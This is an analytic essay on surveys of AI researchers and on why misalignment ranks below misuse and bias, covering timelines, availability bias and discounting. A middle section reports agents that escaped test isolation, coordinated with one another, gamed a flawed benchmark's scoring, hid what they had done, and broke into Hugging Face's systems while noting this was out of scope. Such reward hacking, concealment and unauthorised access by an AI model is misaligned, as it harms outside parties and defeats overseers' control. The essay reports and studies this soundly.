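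For biological weapons, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people compared with five. With so few successes, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so the models might have doubled the success rate or lowered it. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Its results are no reason to rank engineered viruses above bias on past harm, but a single success by a skilled group could kill more people than all other recorded AI harms combined.

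Cyberattacks have a stronger claim to a high ranking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about thirty organisations. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, and said the hackers had succeeded against a small number of targets. But none of the ESPAI's eleven scenarios mentions cyberattacks. The closest one is about dangerous groups and powerful tools, and its only example is engineered viruses.

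The ranking isn't simply a list of the harms AI has already caused. False information leads despite little measured effect on elections, viruses rank high without a known attack, and bias ranks lower despite a long record of real cases. That doesn't make the ranking unreasonable, because AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, and researchers who looked only at past harm would be making the same mistake as the people on Kates's flood plains.

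### A misaligned system outside the laboratory

Until recently, most of the well-known examples of misalignment came from laboratory tests, and a sceptic could say that researchers had set up those tests to produce bad behaviour. But in July 2026, without anyone telling them to, agents built by OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.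 METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff worked at OpenAI's offices alongside a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of these agents had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. They started looking for ways to get a passing score without completing it, and some tried to hide what they had done. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but they went ahead anyway.

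Fortune (2026) gives a milder interpretation, reporting in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test and had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later investigated and disagreed about what the agents were looking for, but not about malice. The lack of malice makes no difference to the argument about misalignment, since the machine in Russell's example has no malice either.

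The incident fits the DeepMind paper's definition of misalignment better than its definition of a mistake, since the agents' reasoning showed that they were breaking the rules. It also bears on the agentic premises, because the agents spent days pursuing the wrong goal, a passing score instead of a fair attempt at the task. They gained access to systems that nobody had given them and tried to avoid detection. In 2023 most ESPAI respondents had put the chance of any leading system taking "actions to attain power" by 2043 at 50% or lower. Whether breaking into another company's servers counts as attaining power is debatable, but it is a step in that direction, and it happened 17 years before that date.

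OpenAI's description of the event changed over the summer. OpenAI (2026) called it a "security incident" in the title of its first statement, published on 21 July. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and traced the behaviour back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, and that its agents also got into other outside systems.

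A sceptic could still reasonably reply that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had asked them to hack something, so it is less surprising that they hacked something else. Also, at most a few per cent of the agents launched joined in. The investigation was limited too, because the METR team spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which it considered often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

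The incident shows that misaligned agents can do real damage outside a company's own systems, which some researchers may have doubted. It is much weaker evidence that such agents could cause a catastrophe, because nobody died and people regained control.

### What should happen to the ranking now

If researchers worry most about harms they have seen, concern about misalignment should have risen since July 2026. The fourth ESPAI, the Delphi study and the ninth wave of LEAP all collected their answers before then, so they can't show whether it has.

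A rise in concern wouldn't prove that availability was responsible, because the incident is also evidence, and a researcher who carefully revised their estimate would become more concerned too. Timing could help to separate the two explanations, since a careful revision should last. Tversky and Kahneman describe how an accident seems more likely for a while after someone passes an overturned car. An increase that disappeared within a year, without new evidence that agents had become safer, would look like this effect.

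Kates's work on floods suggests another possibility. Researchers might become more worried about agents that break into servers, but treat that as the worst that misaligned agents can do. They would then report more concern about AI with wrong goals if a survey question described a security breach, but hardly any more if it described a catastrophe, as the ESPAI's question does.

The incident may also have increased concern about misuse, because it showed that AI agents can carry out a large and complicated cyberattack, and criminals would want such agents. A researcher who used to worry equally about hackers and misaligned systems might now worry more about both, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

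The small Cybernews poll took place three months after agents had attacked Hugging Face on their own, and alignment still ranked below malicious use and structural effects. But nobody had asked a similar group the same question before July, so alignment could have risen a lot and still come third. The answer about malicious use also listed cyberattacks as an example. Someone alarmed mainly by how well AI can hack might have picked that answer, even though no malicious person was behind the Hugging Face attack.

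People who already studied misalignment reacted strongly. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The investigator's opinion is informed, but looking for dangerous behaviour in AI systems is their job, so it is weak evidence of what the average conference author thinks.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies signed, can't replace a survey either, because employees chose whether to sign. Suppose 1,000 out of 20,000 employees signed a letter. The share who agree with it could be 5%, if everyone who agreed signed, or close to 100%, if most of those who agreed were too busy or too worried about their jobs. A survey with a low response rate has a similar problem, but people who disagree can at least have their disagreement counted by answering it, while a letter only records the people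 who sign.

Signing a letter also doesn't show how an employee ranks the risks. They might want slower progress because they fear misaligned agents, because they fear what criminals will do with the next model, or because they want society to have more time to adapt. And the signatories belong to the group that the ESPAI probably underrepresents, so even a perfect count of their opinions couldn't show whether researchers in general had changed their minds.

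Repeating the ESPAI's questions would be much more informative. If about half of the 1,580 respondents rated the scenarios in 2024, and a new round collected as many ratings, chance alone would not usually produce a rise of five percentage points in concern about wrong goals. AI Impacts could also ask respondents whether they had followed the Hugging Face incident and what they thought caused it. If concern about wrong goals rose among researchers who blamed the agents' goals, but not among those who blamed a badly secured test environment, then how researchers explained the harm would matter more than having seen it.

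## Does the order depend on when researchers expect each harm?

When researchers answered the ESPAI in 2023 and 2024, anyone could already make a deepfake, but no AI system was capable enough to escape human control permanently. A researcher who expected such systems only in the distant future could accept all the agentic premises and still rank misalignment low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how people commonly dismiss scenarios of AI catastrophe as too improbable or "too far in the future".

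Researchers could be less concerned about a harm they expect later for any of three reasons. AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, so they may have left out a harm that they expected after that. They may have expected it within thirty years but given it less weight because it was still distant. Or they may have thought it was too early for anyone to do useful work on the problem. If the thirty-year limit explains the ranking, misalignment should rank higher in a survey that covers a longer period. If either of the other reasons explains it, concern should rise as the expected date gets closer.

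### Do researchers expect advanced AI within thirty years?

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The thirty-year limit ran until October 2053, so it doesn't by itself exclude HLMI.

However, when AI Impacts asked researchers about the "full automation of labour", meaning every occupation instead of every task, they gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116, 63 years after the period ends. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in each of the first three rounds, so the gap isn't peculiar to one sample.

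The forecasts for HLMI also depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who were given a list of probabilities and asked when HLMI would reach each one put a 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away. Those who were given a list of dates and asked for the probability at each one put it at 2057, 34 years away. So even the HLMI forecasts fall on both sides of 2053.

Adamczewski (2024) published the respondents' raw answers, before any curve-fitting, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table shows their medians.

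| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Over the thirty years covered by the concern question, the typical chance would be between 30% and 50% for tasks, but between 2% and 10% for occupations. Nobody knows which of these was closer to what researchers had in mind when they rated the scenarios. Adamczewski's method of combining all the answers gives a median date of 2073, twenty years after that period ends, although he is only moderately confident that the two questions should be combined.

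He also shows how much researchers disagree. When he combined the two questions, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. About a quarter therefore put it below 1%, and the thirty-year limit should reduce their concern the most.

Suppose researchers in 2024 were split in the same way, and nobody in this quarter was seriously concerned about badly set goals, purely because of the date. The 46% of researchers who were seriously concerned would then make up 61% of the other three quarters. If this quarter had expected advanced AI sooner and become just as concerned, the total would have risen from 46% to 61%, still eight points below the lowest of the five leading scenarios. On these assumptions, the limit could explain much of the gap but not all of it.

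AI Impacts randomly chose which respondents to ask about tasks and which to ask about occupations. This accidentally provides a better test if respondents answered that question before they rated the scenarios, because one group would have just been thinking about dates around 2047 and the other about dates around 2116. If an early date raises concern about wrong goals, the group asked about tasks should have rated scenarios about wrong goals as more concerning. The same data could also show whether individuals with shorter timelines were more concerned, which the published results don't show.

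### How capable does a dangerous system have to be?

The date of HLMI may be the wrong one to use. Mowshowitz calls the definition "a very high bar", since it covers every task, including physical ones. Respondents expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, but a system could break into a bank's computers without that skill. They gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a whole payment website by 2028.

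Forecasts of how long AI can work unaided are more relevant to the agentic premises. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey launched in April 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. If this ability makes wrong goals dangerous, the danger would begin well within thirty years.

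Other researchers may think that people could control even HLMI, and that the danger starts when machines become vastly better than humans. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that such machines would exist within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance that they would within thirty years. If HLMI arrived in 2047, they would probably not exist by 2053. A researcher with this view could expect HLMI fairly soon and still leave out misalignment when asked about the next thirty years.

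AI Impacts asked how much concern each scenario deserved in the next thirty years. This could mean concern about harm that happens by 2053, or concern that people should have before 2053 about harm that happens later, such as in 2070. On the second reading, the thirty-year limit excludes hardly any harms.

### Other harms that need advanced AI

The ESPAI's two scenarios about the near-full automation of work would also require AI far beyond what was available in 2023. Neither requires AI to have goals of its own, because machines could take every job while doing exactly what their owners want. If researchers rank misalignment low only because they doubt that AI will have such goals, they have no reason to rank these two scenarios low.

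In the chart by Grace and colleagues, the four scenarios that need very advanced AI rank low, at 7th, 9th, 10th and 11th. The 8th is a fairly mild scenario that present systems could bring about, in which people spend less time with one another. In 2023, 47% of respondents were seriously concerned about people losing their economic power to near-full automation, compared with 71% for inequality. Both are economic harms, and the 24-point difference between them is about the same as the gap between wrong goals and the leading scenarios a year later.

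This is probably the best evidence in the ESPAI that timing affects the order. It isn't conclusive, because a scenario in which nearly all work disappears is also more extreme than one in which inequality grows. Grace and colleagues suggest that extreme wording may make a scenario seem less likely, which could happen whatever date people have in mind.

The 47% would also be surprisingly high if researchers ignored everything they expected after 2053. The median respondent who was asked about occupations gave full automation only a 10% chance within fifty years, yet nearly half of those who rated the scenario thought it deserved serious concern within thirty years. Many researchers must be willing to worry about things that they, or at least their colleagues, expect to happen late.

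### How the period changes the ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the period can matter. Two researchers, Anna and Ben, are certain that a system capable of taking control will exist one day. Both think there is a 10% chance that it will have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe soon after it arrives. They also think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody uses AI to cause an equally bad catastrophe. They disagree only about when the system will arrive. Anna expects it fairly early and Ben expects it late.

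The risk of misalignment within a period is the chance that the system has arrived by the end of it, multiplied by 10%. The risk of misuse over *t* years is 1 − 0.999^*t*.

| Period | System has arrived (Anna) | Misalignment risk (Anna) | System has arrived (Ben) | Misalignment risk (Ben) | Misuse risk (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 30 years | 50% | 5% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
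| 100 years | 90% | 9% | 45% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The total risk from misalignment is 10%, and the share of it that falls within a period equals the chance that the system has arrived by the end of it. For Anna, that share is 2% over five years, 50% over thirty and 90% over a century. She ranks misuse first over five years but misalignment first over thirty. Ben ranks misuse first over all three periods, even though he agrees with Anna about how dangerous the system would be.

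Considering a longer period doesn't always raise the risk of misalignment relative to misuse. Anna's two risks are almost equal over a century, because the risk of misuse keeps adding up while the risk from misalignment comes only once, when the system arrives. If instead each new model brought a new chance of disaster, the risk from misalignment would keep adding up too.

Saeri and colleagues limited their Delphi study to the five years up to 2030. Even someone with Anna's expectations would have ranked weapons and cyberattacks above misalignment over that period, so the result is weak evidence about a thirty-year ranking. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked safety and governance researchers about existential catastrophes without a thirty-year limit, and misalignment came out ahead. That fits the example, although those respondents also differed from conference authors in other ways.

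### Extinction within a hundred years

In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment "within the next 100 years". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. A different group, asked without a time limit, gave the same median and a mean of 16.2%.

If we treat the two groups as interchangeable, about 89% of the expected risk falls before 2123 (14.4/16.2). The means differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so the difference could be due to chance, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 3.9 points. Even if it were 3.9, roughly three quarters of the risk would fall before 2123.

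The comparison is useful only if respondents considered the time limit, which people sometimes ignore. At least some seem to have considered it. Without the limit, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% with it, and random variation would rarely produce a six-point difference in groups this large.

These answers also help show which forecast researchers had in mind. Their colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would have taken over every occupation by 2116. If researchers thought extinction could happen only after this had occurred, only a little over half of the risk should fall before 2123. The forecast for HLMI, an 80% chance by 2110, fits the answers much better. So when researchers think about catastrophe, they seem to expect dangerous AI this century rather than next.

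That makes it hard to argue that researchers think the danger is many generations away. But it doesn't show how much of the risk they expect by 2053, and the extinction question covers misuse as well as misalignment.

### Does distance make a harm seem smaller?

A researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2047 might still discount it, just as people value money they will receive in twenty years less than money they receive today. With a discount rate of *r* a year, a harm 24 years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^24 of its full size, which is about a third if the rate is 5%.

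Discounting at ordinary rates is too weak to reverse the order of harms with very unequal expected values. In the earlier example, the large but unlikely harm had an expected value of 50 and the small, nearly certain one 0.95. If the larger harm is 24 years away, their discounted values are equal only at a rate of about 18% a year. Governments usually use a few per cent when they plan roads or flood defences. Few researchers would defend a rate of 18%, but how worried they feel may not follow any consistent rate.

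In 2010 the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman summarised a theory that people think more abstractly about distant things. Something can be distant because it is far off in time or space, happens to other people, or is unlikely. In one of their earlier experiments, students choosing a distant assignment cared more about its value (whether it was interesting), while those choosing one due soon cared more about its practicalities (whether it was easy).

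The theory predicts how people think about a distant harm more clearly than how much they fear it, so it isn't obvious what it implies for misalignment. If researchers think about distant harms abstractly, they should pay more attention to how bad a catastrophe would be than to the steps that lead to it, which should make them worry more about misalignment. But abstract thoughts are also less vivid, which could make them worry less.

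It also suggests that cause and effect could run the other way. Trope and Liberman argue that the kinds of distance are linked, so an event that seems unlikely also tends to feel further away in time. A researcher who doubts that AI will seek power may therefore place the danger in the distant future, then give the date as the reason for not worrying. An interview or survey that records only the date would miss the doubt.

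Climate change offers a rough comparison. In a survey of about 1,800 people in Britain, published in 2012, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who are already worried about a danger may come to see it as closer. Maier and colleagues also challenged the theory itself, arguing in a 2022 preprint that publication bias had substantially inflated the evidence for it. None of these psychologists studied machine learning researchers, so distance remains a plausible reason for low concern, but one without direct support.

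### Is it too early to work on misalignment?

Only a minority of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Some of the rest may have wanted to wait until there were more advanced systems to study. A team that studied how to control AI in 2005 would have known nothing about large language models, so much of its work might be useless now.

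Waiting makes sense only if it leaves enough time to solve the problem. Suppose a solution takes twenty years and people want it ready before there is a 10% chance that advanced AI exists. They should have started by 2007 according to the 2023 forecast for HLMI, or by 2017 according to the forecast for full automation of labour. If the work took five years, they could have waited until 2022 or 2032. The argument for waiting therefore depends at least as much on how hard the problem is as on when AI arrives, and most respondents thought the problem was harder than other AI problems.

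Much of the work on distant dangers overlaps with work on present ones, which also weakens the argument for waiting. A method that shows why a system made a decision could expose a biased hiring tool this year and a hidden goal in a much more capable system later.

#### Near-term and long-term priorities

Several philosophers and ethicists have tried to resolve the dispute between people who work on present harms and people who work on future ones. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four questions: how capable the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain people are about those effects, and how extreme the effects are.

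The ESPAI's scenarios also combine different levels of AI capability, uncertainty and severity. A dictator can watch a population with existing technology, but the dictatorship could last for generations. An engineered virus would be extreme and is still speculative, yet it might not need AI much better than today's. The catastrophe from badly set goals needs very capable AI, is highly uncertain and is as extreme as harms get. A researcher who rates it low and calls it a long-term problem may care less about the date than the uncertainty. They could expect it as early as an engineered virus and still find it harder to believe.

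In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher separated the evaluation of a risk, such as how likely misalignment is and when it might do harm, from the politics of risk, such as who gains attention or money when people talk about it. A researcher who says that misalignment can wait may be making either kind of claim, but only a claim about the risk itself depends on a forecast. Critics who make the distraction argument mainly object to the attention that talk of extinction receives, and they could keep that objection even if HLMI were two years away.

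### Did concern rise as the dates came closer?

If researchers rank misalignment low because they expect it late, their concern about it should have grown as their forecasts moved earlier. The ESPAI has no long series of ratings for the scenarios about wrong goals, and Grace and colleagues chart the 2023 ratings without giving the numbers. The closest substitute is the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

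| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Between 2116 and 2164 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

Researchers' timelines and their concern about safety changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for HLMI hardly moved and the one for full automation moved later, but support for safety research rose by 19 points. Grace and colleagues also report that respondents came to see Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder, and that their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome from HLMI fell from 20% to 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but support for safety research rose by only two points, and the average estimate of the chance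 of an extremely bad outcome fell.

From 2023 to 2024, the forecast dates moved earlier again and the mean estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about two percentage points. This rise fits the explanation, but it is small. Concern may also take years to adjust to a new forecast. Still, the series provides little evidence that researchers' worries closely follow their timelines.

Specialists' views on timing have changed more. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has worked on alignment for years, so his warning is evidence about the danger but not about what the typical conference author believes.

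In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 68 of the 103 researchers who responded thought that artificial general intelligence already existed or would arrive within five years. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

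Fewer than 29 respondents chose alignment as the main danger, so even if all of them were among the 68, at least 40 of the 68, or 59%, chose something else. A distant date can't explain their choice, unless they think misalignment will become dangerous only with superintelligence. Some may well think so, and only 5.9% of respondents said superintelligence already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25.
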